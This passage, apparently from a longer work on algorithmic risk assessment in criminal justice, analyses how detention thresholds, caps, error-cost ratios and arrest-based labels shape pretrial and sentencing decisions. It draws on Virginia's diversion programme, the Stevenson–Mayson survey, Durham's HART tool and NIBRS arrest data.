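The eligibility rule gives the strangest result. It protects 30 of the 50 people in group D, whose risk is 40%, but leaves 400 other people eligible for detention. Without a second limit, the system detains all 400, including 200 people from group A, whose risk is 2%. With a penalty of 0.10 per detention, the same rule would lead to 80 detentions and prevent about 18 offences. The Bail Reform Act also combines an eligibility rule with further requirements.

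### When the risks change

In the table's first two rows, the price and the cap select the same 200 people. Now suppose that every risk halves, perhaps because the county has improved its supervision of released defendants, so that group C's risk is 8% and group D's is 20%. At a price of 0.10, only group D is worth detaining, so the system detains only 50 people. Under the cap, it still detains 200. It always detains as many people as the cap allows, because each detention prevents some expected offences and the objective doesn't reward leaving cells empty. The 200 detentions now prevent 22 offences instead of 44.

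This doesn't contradict Proposition 3.3, which pairs prices with detention rates in one population at a time. A price of 0.10 corresponded to a rate of 20% before the change and corresponds to 5% after it. A legislature that had chosen the 20% cap as a convenient way to express the price would have to keep recalculating the cap, or defendants would get no benefit from becoming safer. A bound on the false positive rate has nearly the same defect, because the system still detains people until it reaches the bound.

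A cap on detentions has one advantage over a penalty for each detention, because it uses only the ranking of defendants and doesn't depend on whether the probabilities are right. Suppose a tool estimates everyone's risk at more than twice its true level, so that group B appears to have a risk of 11% instead of 5%. A penalty of 0.10 would then lead the court to hold 500 people, while a 20% cap would lead it to hold the same 200 as before. A county can also check a cap by counting the people in its jail. A designer could combine a penalty of 0.10 with a 20% cap, so that the cap applied only if the penalty alone would allow the court to hold more than 20% of defendants.

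A cap expressed as a percentage also depends on which defendants are counted. If the police arrest 250 more people like those in group A, the court has 1,250 defendants and a 20% cap rises from 200 detentions to 250. The system fills the 50 extra places with people from group B, whose risk is only 5%. They are no more dangerous than before, and the court would have released them if the police had made fewer arrests. The bound on the false positive rate also loosens, from 125 detentions to 154, because the new arrests add many people who would not offend and whom the court releases. A fixed cap of 200 people would avoid this problem.

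### An average standard and an individual one

A rule requiring that at least 30% of detained people would have offended permits many detentions of people whose risk is below 30%, although it sounds like it forbids them.

The court can begin with group D. Of its 50 members, 20 would offend, 5 more than the standard requires. Each person from group C adds 0.16 expected offences, 0.14 less than the required 0.30. Dividing 5 by 0.14 gives 35.7, so the court can add 35 people from group C. Of the 85 people then detained, 25.6 would be expected to offend, which gives a precision of 30.1%.

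Each of those 35 people has a risk of 16%, little more than half the stated standard. The court could not hold them if group D didn't exist, because detaining only people from group C would give a precision of 16%. If group D's risk rose from 40% to 60%, the court could hold 107 people from group C, even though their own risk hadn't changed. The standard would also allow the court to hold group D along with 17 people from group A, whose risk is 2%. A system designed only to prevent offences would not select them, but an official with some other reason for wanting them in jail could hold them and still comply.

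An individual minimum of 30% rules out all of these detentions. It also ensures a precision of at least 30%, but requiring a precision of 30% would not ensure a minimum risk for each person detained. In the example, 5.6 more offences are expected under the stricter rule because the 35 people are not detained.

The individual minimum selects the same 50 people as a penalty term of 0.30 per detention would, but the two differ if the benefits change. Suppose the legislature counts each violent offence double. With the penalty term, detention is worthwhile when twice the risk exceeds 0.30, so the threshold drops to 15% and the court holds all of group C. Under the individual minimum, it still holds 50 people. A large enough benefit can outweigh the penalty term but cannot override the minimum. The same moral difference separates weighing the harm of detention against its benefits from prohibiting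 detention.

Even an individual minimum protects people only to the extent that the tool can distinguish their risks. A cruder tool might put the 50 people from group D and the same 35 from group C into a single "high risk" category. It would give everyone in that category an estimate of 30.1%, and it could still be perfectly calibrated. All 85 would meet the individual minimum, so the court would again detain people whose risk is 16%.

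### Virginia's 25% target

Virginia wrote a numerical target of this kind into law in 1994. It concerned the sentencing of convicted people, so the law of pretrial detention did not apply, but the state had to solve the same design problem. According to *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019), the legislature had abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crime, and it hoped to free prison beds by punishing some nonviolent offenders in other ways.

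In the Code of Virginia's *§ 17.1-803. Powers and duties*, the legislature required a new sentencing commission to develop a risk assessment tool and then determine, "with due regard for public safety needs", whether placing 25% of eligible offenders in alternative sanctions was feasible. If it was not, the commission had to report back. In a later presentation, the Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission (2008) listed the 25% as a goal and left out the question of feasibility.

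The statute also did not make clear what the 25% target was a percentage of. *Offender Risk Assessment in Virginia* (Ostrom, Kleiman and colleagues, 2002), an evaluation of the pilot programme, reports that more than 25% of property and drug offenders were already receiving sentences without incarceration, such as probation. Read literally, the target required no change. The Commission instead took it to mean 25% of those who would otherwise go to prison or jail.

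People first had to be eligible for the programme. The legislature excluded anyone with a current or past violent felony conviction. The Commission limited the programme to drug, fraud and larceny cases in which the state's sentencing guidelines recommended incarceration, and excluded people who had sold an ounce or more of cocaine.

To choose a cut-off, the Commission studied 2,013 fraud, drug and larceny offenders released in 1991 and 1992, and checked which had a new felony conviction by the end of 1995. It used the results to build an eleven-factor score. It estimated that recommending diversion for everyone with nine points or fewer would reach the 25% target, and that about 12% of those people would be convicted of another felony within three years. The Commission considered this safe enough. But the 12% was an average, so some of those people presumably had a higher risk.

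Once the Commission had converted the target into a cutoff of nine points, the rule was a fixed threshold rather than a quota, so the share of offenders at or below it could change with the population. At first the share changed very little. Ostrom and colleagues found that 485 of the 2,043 eligible offenders in the six pilot circuits, or 24%, scored nine or less.

Judges were free to ignore the tool's recommendations. They diverted 270 of the 485 people it recommended for diversion, and another 404 it did not. In total they diverted 33% of eligible offenders, well over the target, but 60% of those diverted had scored above the cut-off. The definition of diversion was also generous. If the guidelines recommended prison, a term in a local jail counted as diversion, and 45% of the diverted offenders whom the evaluators followed received jail time.

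Virginia introduced a revised tool statewide in July 2002. The Commission again set the cut-off to pick out the 25% of defendants with the lowest risk, and raised it by three points two years later. Judges saw a ticked box recommending "alternative punishment" for anyone below the cut-off. They could look up the exact score, but it only ranked defendants and did not give the probability of a new conviction. A judge who wanted to decide how to weigh detention against new convictions, or to set a minimum risk for detaining an individual, would have lacked the information to do so.

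Stevenson and Doleac compared defendants just below the statewide tool's cut-off with similar defendants just above it. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter, so the recommendation influenced judges. Still, when the tool recommended diversion, judges followed it in only 44% of cases.

They then looked for a net reduction in incarceration under the programme and found none. They compared eligible defendants before and after July 2002, using the change among ineligible defendants over the same period to allow for other trends. In the *Online Appendix* (2023) to the published article, one version of the estimate is a rise of one percentage point, with a standard error of about 0.9, which makes a fall of even one point unlikely.

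Judges seem to have treated a missing recommendation as a reason to sentence more harshly. Sentences fell by about 7% for the fifth of defendants with the lowest predicted risk and rose by about 10% for the fifth with the highest. The legislature had set a target for the people to be diverted but none for everyone else, so harsher treatment of everyone else could cancel out the leniency towards those diverted.

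The target also had no baseline. According to the appendix, about 79% of eligible defendants were incarcerated in the period before the statewide tool, so roughly 21% were already avoiding both jail and prison. Some of the others must have received jail instead of a recommended prison term, which would also have counted as diversion. Virginia could therefore have approached or passed 25% without the tool changing any sentences.

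In their published article, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that the programme brought no detectable gain in public safety and no detectable fall in incarceration. The 2019 paper of the same name estimated that new felony convictions within three years rose by about one percentage point, but that increase may not be real, because it is slightly smaller and not statistically significant in one of the appendix's later versions.

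Part of the reason may be that the tool ranked people poorly. It had only a 58% chance of ranking someone with a later felony conviction above someone without one, compared with 50% for guessing. Stevenson and Doleac built a more complex model with more information, and it reached 59%, so the Commission had not overlooked an easy improvement. This low accuracy matters for any cap or quota, because the ranking decides who fills the places.

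Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the recommendations. The incarceration rate would have fallen by about 19 percentage points if every low-risk defendant had avoided incarceration, but by about 7 if those facing prison had instead received a year in jail. The effect of the 25% target therefore depended heavily on what counted as diversion, and the legislature's definition was loose enough to include jail.

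The programme still exists, with separate tools for drug cases and for larceny and fraud. The Commission's *2025 Annual Report* (2025) covers 4,225 assessments in the latest fiscal year. The tools recommended an alternative for 49% of the people assessed, about twice the legislature's original target. Judges imposed one in about half of those cases, or 24% of everyone assessed, which almost exactly matches the target. About a third of the alternatives included a jail term in place of prison.

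## Weighing a needless detention against a missed offence

Virginia's legislature set its 25% target without stating how much new crime it would accept for each extra person kept out of prison. Anyone who chooses a detention threshold has to make this kind of judgement. It can be expressed as an *error-cost ratio*, which is how many times worse it is to miss an offence than to jail somebody who would not have committed one. Legal scholars have used such ratios since the 1960s, mostly to explain how sure a jury should be before it convicts.

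### From a ratio to a threshold

Suppose a court considers a missed offence ten times as bad as a needless detention. Count a needless detention as 1 unit of harm and a missed offence as 10, and let *p* be the defendant's risk. Releasing her then carries an expected harm of 10*p*. Detaining her carries an expected harm of 1 − *p*, because that is the chance that she would not have offended. Detention does less harm when

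10p > 1 − p

which means when *p* is above 1/11, or about 9%. If the court instead considers a needless detention ten times as bad as a missed offence, the same steps give 10/11, or about 91%. In general,

threshold = (harm of a needless detention) ÷ (harm of a needless detention + harm of a missed offence)

In the invented population of 1,000, a court using the 9% threshold detains the 200 people in groups C and D, while a court using the 91% threshold releases everyone.

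According to Jellema (2025), in *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory*, the law professor John Kaplan published this analysis in 1967 and Alan Cullison developed it independently. Both were writing about criminal trials. They took their ratio from the English jurist William Blackstone, who wrote in 1769 that "it is better that ten guilty persons escape, than that one innocent suffer". If that means a false conviction is ten times as bad as a false acquittal, a jury should convict only when it is at least 91% sure. Voltaire's ratio was two to one, which gives a threshold of 67%, and Benjamin Franklin's was a hundred to one, which gives 99%. The formula converts each ratio into a threshold but does not determine which ratio to use.

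### Ten times as bad, or ten times as many

Blackstone's remark can also be read to mean that courts should free about ten guilty people for every innocent person they convict. Many scholars assumed that a 91% threshold for conviction would produce this ratio. DeKay (1996), in *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof*, showed that it need not, because the number of errors of each kind also depends on how many defendants are guilty and how well juries can tell them from the innocent. Suppose prosecutors bring 1,000 cases, and the evidence in each makes guilt exactly 95% likely. Juries using a 91% threshold would convict everyone, including 50 innocent people, and free no guilty ones.

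The same happens with detention. In the invented population, a court that considers a missed offence ten times as bad as a needless detention should expect 156 needless detentions and 25 missed offences, or about six to one. If every risk halves but the court's view of the harms stays the same, it detains only group D. It should then expect 40 needless detentions and between 24 and 25 missed offences, or less than two to one.

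The court could aim directly for ten needless detentions per missed offence, but it would then also have to detain about 65 people from group B. Each of them has a 5% chance of committing an offence that counts for 10 units of harm, so detaining one prevents 0.5 units of expected harm. Each detention also has a 95% chance of being needless, which adds 0.95 units. Detaining these people would therefore do nearly twice as much harm as it prevented. DeKay concludes that the mistake is wanting a particular ratio of errors, not using probability thresholds.

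The Supreme Court has generally compared the harms of the two kinds of error rather than their numbers. In *In re Winship* (1970), Justice Harlan wrote that the choice of a standard of proof should reflect the "comparative social disutility" of the two errors. According to DeKay, the Court has never committed to a particular ratio, either of harms or of numbers of errors.

### Counting correct decisions

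Kaplan's formula covers needless detentions and missed offences but leaves out the two ways a court can be right. Laurence Tribe proposed a version with all four outcomes in 1971, and Larry Laudan and Harry Saunders later simplified it. Write *U* for the *utility* of an outcome, a score for how good or bad it is compared with the others. The threshold is then

(U_TN − U_FP) ÷ [(U_TP − U_FN) + (U_TN − U_FP)]

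where TN, FP, TP and FN stand for true negatives, false positives, true positives and false negatives. This is the general threshold of Babii and colleagues, with each net loss written as a difference between two utilities.

Erik Lillquist's scores for a criminal trial, which Jellema reports, show the effect. Lillquist gave a true acquittal 0, a true conviction 1, a false acquittal −1 and a false conviction −10. A false conviction is ten times as bad as a false acquittal, as in Blackstone, but the threshold for conviction is 10 ÷ (2 + 10), or 83%, because convicting a guilty person also counts as a benefit. Laudan and Saunders collected several proposals that accept the ten-to-one ratio and found that their thresholds ranged from 55% to 95%.

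Subtracting 10 from all four of Lillquist's scores leaves the differences between them and the threshold unchanged. But a false conviction now scores −20 and a false acquittal −11, a ratio of less than two to one. DeKay compares utility to temperature. 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, because the zero on the Celsius scale is arbitrary, and utility has no natural zero either. "Ten times as bad" therefore means little until someone specifies which outcome counts as zero.

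Jellema works through a case closer to pretrial detention. An imaginary law allows a court to send people with several convictions for violence to a treatment facility for up to two years. Jellema first makes a missed offence ten times as bad as a needless detention, and arrives at a threshold of about 10%. Finding this far too low, Jellema goes back to the scores and revises them:

| Outcome | Revised score |
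|---|---|
| Missed offence | −1 |
| Needless detention | −0.7 |
| Detaining someone who would have offended | −0.35 |
| Releasing someone who would not offend | 0 |

The threshold is 0.7 ÷ 1.7, or 41%, when only the errors count. It rises to 0.7 ÷ (0.65 + 0.7), or 52%, when all four outcomes count, because detention harms even the person who would have offended, so preventing an offence gains 0.65 instead of 1.

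Jellema calls this procedure *reflective equilibrium*, a philosophers' term for adjusting one's principles and one's judgements about cases until they agree. It makes the assumptions easy to dispute, but it gives little independent support to the result, because Jellema had proposed a standard of around 50% before choosing the scores. Someone content with a 10% threshold could have stopped at the first attempt. Still, people do seem to need to check what their first answers imply. In a 1981 study that Jellema cites, Stuart Nagel and colleagues asked people to compare false convictions with false acquittals. Some gave answers that implied a surprisingly low standard for conviction, and changed them when the researchers pointed this out.

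### Whose detention counts as a harm

How far the threshold moves depends on the harm the court assigns to jailing someone who would have offended. Let *L* be the harm detention does to the person held, and *H* the harm of the offence.

If the court counts *L* only when the detention is needless, the expected loss is (1 − *p*)*L* from detaining someone and *pH* from releasing her. Detention is better when *p* is above *L* ÷ (*L* + *H*), which is Kaplan's threshold. If the court counts *L* for everybody it holds, detention brings a certain loss of *L* and prevents an expected loss of *pH*, so it is better only when *p* is above *L* ÷ *H*. That fraction is the weight on each detention in the objective of Corbett-Davies and colleagues.

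| Harm of the offence (H) compared with harm of the detention (L) | Threshold if only needless detentions count | Threshold if every detention counts |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as great | 9% | 10% |
| Twice as great | 33% | 50% |
| Equal | 50% | Never detain |
| Half as great | 67% | Never detain |

A designer who thinks the offence is far worse than the detention can ignore the distinction between counting every detention as a harm and counting only needless ones. But if the two harms are equal, a court that counts only needless detentions will detain anyone who is more likely than not to offend, while a court that counts every detention will detain nobody, since no one's risk can be above 100%. Jellema's revised scores fall between these positions because they count the harm of detention at half its size when the person would have offended. Counting it in full would raise the threshold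 for detention from 52% to 70%.

Richard Lempert reasoned in 1976 that correct decisions can be left out of the weighing because an ideal decision-maker has nothing to regret after making one. Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson reply that this makes sense only after a conviction, when the harm to the person is at least in theory deserved. Jellema quotes them as saying that even correct preventive decisions "subordinate the welfare of the detained person to the public good".

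Their reply seems right for pretrial detention, which *Salerno* upheld as regulation, not punishment. If an objective counts no harm from jailing the 44 people in groups C and D who would have offended, it treats their time in jail as deserved, even though they have not committed those offences.

### Asking people to compare jail with crime

*L* and *H* have no market price, so Stevenson and Mayson (2022), in *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, tried to measure one against the other with a survey. They took current law as given, including the courts' view that detention is lawful when the government's interest in safety outweighs the individual's interest in liberty. From this they drew two principles: detention must prevent more harm than it inflicts, and a court may not discount the harm to the person it detains, because the law forbids punishment before trial. They present these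 principles as a minimum, so a detention that satisfied them could still fail the other requirements of a statute such as the Bail Reform Act.

Respondents began by listing what would be hard about being in jail and about being the victim of a crime. They then chose repeatedly between the two, such as between spending a month in jail and being burgled. Anyone who chose the month had to consider a longer term, such as a year. Finally, all respondents stated how much time in jail would be as bad as the crime. The survey covered burglary, robbery and serious assault.

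Stevenson explained on UVA Law's podcast *Common Law* (S4 Ep 7) why the questions used the first person. She expected that if they had been about a man called George going to jail and a woman called Maria being burgled, people would have assumed that George had done something bad and cared less about him.

The median respondent considered one day in jail as bad as a burglary, three days as bad as a robbery, and a month as bad as a serious assault. To justify jailing someone for a month, a court would have to expect to prevent 30 burglaries, ten robberies or one serious assault. In the formula, *L* equals *H* for a month in jail and a serious assault. A court that counts every detention would therefore only break even by jailing someone who was certain to commit one assault. If it counted only needless detentions, it could detain anyone with a risk above 50%.

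These thresholds depend on time as well as probability. In The Appeal's *Virtually No One is Dangerous Enough to Justify Jail*, Mayson and Stevenson suggest that a 50% chance of a serious assault within two weeks might justify two weeks in jail, since two such detentions would prevent one assault, on average, for about a month of jail. A 50% chance spread over six months would not justify six months in jail, because preventing one assault would then take a year of jail. The survey in effect gives a rate of one serious assault prevented per month of jail. Releasing people sooner does not improve the rate unless the danger is concentrated in the early days.

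Suppose group D's 40% risk is the risk of committing a serious assault during a six-month wait for trial. Detaining all 50 people would take 300 months of jail to prevent 20 assaults, or 15 months per assault. By the median respondent's standard, the detentions would do 15 times as much harm as they prevented. Stevenson and Mayson conclude that no existing tool can identify people who are dangerous enough to detain on this basis.

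### How far to trust the answers

Stevenson told the UVA Law podcast that there was "a lot of agreement about how bad jail is". The median answers agreed across race, gender and social class. They were also almost identical among people who had been in jail or been the victim of a crime, or whose loved ones had. But individual answers varied enormously, as the study's table of percentiles shows (reproduced in Carter 2021, *Visualizing Relative Harm and Detention*). The last column below converts the answers about assault into thresholds for a 30-day detention, assuming that the harm of jail grows in proportion to time.

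| Respondent's place in the ranking | Jail time as bad as a serious assault | Risk of assault within 30 days needed to justify 30 days in jail |
|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 1 day | Never justified |
| 25th percentile | 5 days | Never justified |
| Median | 1 month | 100% |
| 75th percentile | 6 months | 17% |
| 90th percentile | 3.5 years | 2% |

The median is a reasonable summary, but a legislature that adopted it would be settling a disagreement, since the threshold falls from certainty at the median to 2% at the 90th percentile.

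The assumption that harm is proportional to the length of detention is also doubtful. Someone who loses her job after two days in jail cannot lose it again if she is held for two more. If the harm is greatest at the start, scaling down from the harm of a month's detention understates the harm of a short one.

The survey left out the crimes that judges may fear most. In *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, Stevenson and Mayson explain that they did not expect the method to work for murder, rape or domestic violence. Almost everyone would accept a lifetime in jail to avoid being murdered, so the answers would be useless. They suggest assuming a value for these crimes relative to the ones they studied. If a killing were 100 times as bad as a serious assault, a 1% chance of a killing within the month would justify a month in jail. The claim that almost nobody is dangerous enough to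 detain therefore depends partly on a value that the survey could not measure.

Respondents also compared only the direct harm to themselves. Yang's *Toward an Optimal Bail System* (2017) sorts the harms and expenses of pretrial detention into five categories: loss of freedom, wrongful conviction, later consequences of detention, effects on other people, and the cost of running jails. Crime also does wider harm, such as causing fear in a neighbourhood. Stevenson and Mayson did not measure the effects omitted on each side, but they expect their main result to hold despite these omissions.

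In Inquest's *Choosing Freedom*, Stevenson, Mayson, Jane Bambauer and Andrea Roth acknowledge that people may not be able to imagine jail or a crime accurately, and ask whose answers should count. Bambauer and Roth, who had independently used the same method to study prison sentences, found that women were more willing than men to suffer a physical attack to avoid prison. Stevenson and Mayson found no significant difference by gender. If the difference is real, it is unclear how a court should use it. The arithmetic would imply a lower threshold for detaining men, which would be difficult to defend.

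Other surveys have found much sharper divisions. Jellema describes one in which Nicholas Scurich and Richard John asked about the use of restraints in psychiatric hospitals. The median former patient considered one unnecessary restraint as bad as 141 failures to restrain someone who needed it. The median psychiatrist considered one such failure as bad as seven unnecessary restraints. Kaplan's formula would put the patients' threshold at about 99% and the psychiatrists' at about 13%.

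A deeper objection is that a respondent who would rather suffer a burglary than spend a day in jail is trading one harm in her own life for another, whereas a court that detains a defendant harms one person to protect someone else. Stevenson and Mayson appeal to John Rawls's idea that people should choose principles of justice without knowing their own place in society. A person who might turn out to be either the detainee or the victim has reason to weigh both harms equally. But they recognise that many thoughtful people believe the state may never jail a responsible adult solely to prevent a future crime, however much harm that would prevent.

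Others would object that the survey gives defendants too much weight. If a man has credibly threatened his neighbour, it can seem unfair to value his freedom as highly as her safety. Stevenson and Mayson see the appeal of this view and do not claim to resolve the conflict, but they find it very hard to reconcile giving his freedom less weight with the presumption of innocence. A court that gave his welfare half the weight of hers would lower the threshold for a month's detention from 100% to 50%. It would have to explain why an accusation not yet tested at trial reduces the value of his time.

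### The ratios in working tools

Some developers build into the tool a ratio of how serious one type of error is relative to the other. The statistician Richard Berk did this in Philadelphia when forecasting which people on probation or parole would be charged with murder or attempted murder. Berk has argued that it matters more for a model to avoid the more serious errors than to be accurate overall.

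Durham Constabulary, a police force in the north of England, took the same approach with its Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART). The tool was designed for custody officers, who decide after an arrest whether to bail suspects, hold them, prosecute them or deal with them out of court. It combines the votes of 509 decision trees to place each suspect in one of three groups. "High risk" means the tool forecasts a serious offence within two years, "moderate risk" a less serious one, and "low risk" none. Urwin (2016), in *Algorithmic Forecasting of Offender Dangerousness for Police Custody Officers*, explains that the force decided the cost ratios, and that it considered the worst error to be a low-risk rating for someone who then committed a serious offence. The developers accepted more errors of other kinds to make this one rare.

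Urwin tested HART on 14,882 custody events from 2013 that the developers had not used to build it. In 108 of these, HART rated the suspect low risk and the suspect went on to commit a serious offence. In 332, it rated the suspect high risk and the suspect committed no offence. Counting every mistake about who was high risk, HART produced about 2.2 false positives for each false negative, down from 2.8 in the data used to build it.

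Urwin calls these figures cost ratios, but they are ratios of actual errors, so DeKay's warning applies to them. The model was the same in both sets of data, so the force's view of the relative harms cannot explain the fall from 2.8 to 2.2. Some of Urwin's other measures rose. The ratio of the two most extreme errors went from 2.2 to about 3.1 (332 to 108), which Urwin took as a sign that the model had become more cautious. None of these counts shows how much worse the force considered a missed serious offence, because that would require the weights the developers used.

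HART leans the opposite way from Blackstone, who thought it worse to punish the innocent than to free the guilty. The best defence is that a suspect whom HART wrongly rates as high risk may lose the chance to have the case dealt with out of court, which is a smaller harm than a conviction and a prison sentence. The psychologist John Monahan made a similar argument in 1977 about emergency commitment to psychiatric hospitals. As Jellema quotes him, it might be better for ten false positives to "suffer commitment for three days" than for one false negative to go free and kill someone in that time.

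Monahan's ratio is plausible for the case he describes, where three days in hospital are weighed against a killing, but it does not carry over to other cases, such as three months in jail weighed against a punch. Douglas Mossman replied that many assaults frighten their victims without doing much physical harm, and that needless confinement can ruin a career or a marriage. Similarly, a ratio that Durham chose for its full range of custody decisions would not automatically suit the decision to hold a suspect, because detention does far more harm than a lost chance of diversion.

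### Who should choose

Judges who choose their own thresholds choose very different ones. Monahan and Eric Silver asked judges how likely violence would have to be to justify a short involuntary hospital commitment, and the answers ranged from 1% to 56%, as Jellema reports. Verbal standards do not necessarily help. In an experiment by Dorothy Kagehiro, instructions using phrases such as "very likely" and "extremely likely" led to essentially the same verdicts.

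Judges also have a personal stake in avoiding one of the errors. When a judge releases someone who commits a serious crime, the press may report it and she may even lose her job, as Stevenson points out on the podcast. But nobody can tell when she detains someone needlessly. A police force that chooses the ratio for its own tool presumably feels the same pressure.

Leaving the choice to developers also hides it. Whether a 50% risk counts as "high" depends on how one weighs the errors, and a judge who sees only the label may assume a different weighing from the one the developers used. Scurich has therefore argued for reporting probabilities instead of categories. Forensic experts may well understand the consequences of detention better than a judge, but this does not give them the authority to decide how much those consequences matter.

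Tribe thought lawmakers should use models like Kaplan's to set standards for the whole trial system, but that judges and juries should not use them in individual cases. The Supreme Court took a similar view of standards of proof in *Santosky v. Kramer* (1982), a parental rights case, holding that the standard must be "calibrated in advance". Litigants can then know beforehand how the law divides the risk of error between them.

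Lillquist and Fredrick Vars object that a fixed number cannot fit every case. Jellema's examples support their objection, since a few days' confinement to prevent a killing might justify a threshold of 9%, while two years' confinement to prevent a minor assault might require 91%. But the right threshold varies mainly with the seriousness of the offence and the length of the detention, and a legislature can account for both by setting several thresholds. In The Appeal, Mayson and Stevenson recommend laws that specify the probability, the type of harm and the period. They knew of no statute or court that had attached a numerical probability to a defined period.

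Stevenson and Mayson suspect that lawmakers and ordinary citizens, like judges, care less about people in jail than about potential victims. Even so, a legislature would have to choose its ratio in public, before anyone knew which defendants it would affect. It could also make the resulting threshold a minimum that judges may raise for a particular defendant but not lower.

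## Arrests as a stand-in for offences

A legislature that forbids detention below a 10% risk presumably means a 10% risk of an offence, but the tools courts use estimate the risk of an arrest. The difference matters mainly because police catch a larger share of offenders in some places than in others. Statisticians use the term *label bias* when the recorded outcome differs systematically from the outcome of interest.

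### What a recorded arrest depends on

Let *p* be the chance that a released person offends, *a* the chance that police arrest her if she does, and *f* the chance that they arrest her if she does not. Then

chance of a recorded arrest = p·a + (1 − p)·f

A tool fitted to arrest records estimates the whole sum, while the court wants to know *p*.

Suppose the 150 people in group C of the invented population, who all have a 16% risk of committing a violent offence, live in two neighbourhoods, 75 in Eastside and 75 in Westside. Police patrol Eastside heavily and arrest 75% of the people there who offend and 2% of those who don't. In Westside, they arrest 40% of the people who offend and 1% of those who don't.

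| | Eastside | Westside |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of an offence | 16% | 16% |
| Chance of offending and being arrested | 12.0% | 6.4% |
| Chance of being arrested without offending | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| Total chance of arrest | 13.7% | 7.2% |

With enough data, a tool would report a risk of 13.7% for people in Eastside and 7.2% for people in Westside, and both figures would be accurate for arrests. A court with a 10% threshold would jail all 75 people from Eastside and release all 75 from Westside, although the two groups are equally dangerous. A county that checked the tool by comparing its predictions with later arrests would find nothing wrong.

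Solving the equation for *p* shows what a threshold on arrests means in terms of offences. A threshold of *t* corresponds to an offence risk of

(t − f) ÷ (a − f)

A 10% threshold on arrests is therefore an 11% threshold on offences in Eastside and a 23% threshold in Westside. Lowering it to 7% would include both halves of group C, but the court would then jail an Eastside resident whose risk of offending is 8% and release a Westside resident whose risk is 14%. No single threshold on arrests treats the two neighbourhoods alike. If *a* and *f* were the same for everyone, the county could convert its threshold once, and the ranking of defendants would not change.

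A defendant's record partly reveals where she lives, even though the PSA does not use her address. Someone who has committed four offences would have three arrests on average in Eastside and between one and two in Westside. Pending charges and convictions usually begin with an arrest, so the Eastside resident would tend to score higher for the same conduct.

### Arrests for violence

In *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) examined how much the chance of arrest varies for violent crime. They used data from 16 states for 2007 to 2016, taken from the National Incident-Based Reporting System (NIBRS), in which police agencies describe each incident to the FBI. They kept only incidents with one victim and one offender, each recorded as Black or white, which left about 3.5 million, and calculated how often an incident led to an arrest.

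| Offence | Incidents | Arrest rate, white offenders | Arrest rate, Black offenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murder and non-negligent manslaughter | 9,181 | 73% | 67% |
| Forcible rape | 103,309 | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 101,133 | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 596,324 | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 2,669,399 | 57% | 43% |

Police arrested white offenders at a higher rate in every category, contrary to what many critics of risk assessment would expect. Much of the gap reflects differences between cities. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest, and 89% of the offenders were Black. In Nashville, 54% led to an arrest, and 57% of the offenders were Black. Each city arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates, but Memphis accounted for half of Tennessee's incidents with Black offenders and only 5% of those with white offenders, so its low arrest rate lowered the state's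 rate for Black offenders much more than its rate for white offenders. Detroit had a similar effect in Michigan.

Fogliato and colleagues then used regression to adjust for the circumstances of each crime, such as the weapon, the injury, and whether the victim knew the offender. White robbers were still more likely to be arrested. For assault the difference almost disappeared, and for rape and murder it was not statistically significant. But the association with race changed in size, and sometimes in direction, when the researchers gave more weight to some kinds of incident than others. In simple assaults on Black victims, for example, a white offender appeared less likely to be arrested. They concluded that a single figure for the effect of race would be misleading.

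Arrest rates are low in places with more Black offenders, possibly because police put less effort into solving the less serious crimes against Black victims, or because residents who distrust the police are less willing to help them. The data cannot separate the two explanations.

For a detention threshold, the differences between places and offences matter at least as much as the difference between races. Fewer than 35% of simple assaults in Arkansas led to an arrest, compared with 82% in Vermont. Ignoring wrongful arrests, a man with a 16% risk of committing a simple assault that the police hear about would have about a 9% chance of arrest in Nashville and a 4% chance in Memphis. A man likely to commit rape would look safer than one equally likely to commit aggravated assault, because rape rarely leads to an arrest.

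These rates cover only crimes that the police know about. Fogliato and colleagues cite a national survey which found that victims reported about two in five violent crimes in 2019. If that share applied to simple assaults in both cities, the chance that an assault led to an arrest would be about 22% in Nashville and 10% in Memphis. *Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis* (2025) summarises research which found that people report more crime when they regard the police as just and legitimate. One study also found that people in poorer neighbourhoods were less willing to report crime, though a later analysis found this only among men. Counting unreported crimes could therefore widen or narrow the gaps in the table. The data also count a wrongful arrest as a solved crime and record most Hispanic people as white, and the 16 states do not represent the whole country.

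### Offences that police go looking for

Police usually learn of a robbery from the victim. They learn of most drug and traffic offences by looking for them, so the chance of arrest for these offences depends much more on where police look.

For drugs, the racial gap runs the other way. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) cites surveys suggesting that white people are at least as likely as Black people to use or sell drugs, although Black people are more than twice as likely to be arrested for it. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) describes two studies that link such gaps to how police are deployed. Katherine Beckett and colleagues found that police in Seattle concentrated on certain areas and, as a result, arrested Black people who delivered drugs at a higher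 rate than white people who did so. William Cai and colleagues used mobile phone movements to measure speeding, and found that the number of speeding tickets varied between neighbourhoods even after they adjusted for how much people sped. This is unusually strong evidence because it measures the conduct directly and doesn't rely on police records or on what people admit.

Evaluators of risk tools often respond by testing them only on arrests for violence, which one source quoted by Fogliato and colleagues calls "the most unbiased criterion" available. They do this because the racial make-up of people arrested for violence roughly matches victims' descriptions of offenders in surveys, earlier studies of police data found no higher arrest rate for Black offenders, and officers have less discretion over whether to make an arrest for a violent crime.

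This defence answers the claim that violent arrests generally exaggerate offending by Black people, since the NIBRS data suggest the opposite. Violence is also closer to the danger that can justify detention, and a court has little reason to hold someone because he may be caught with drugs. But besides rough equality between races, a threshold also requires the chance of arrest to be similar across places and types of offence, and the same NIBRS data show that it is not.

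A better label also doesn't change the inputs. The 21-year-old man in the earlier PSA example got both of his points on the violence scale from a pending charge and a misdemeanour conviction, neither of which has to involve violence.

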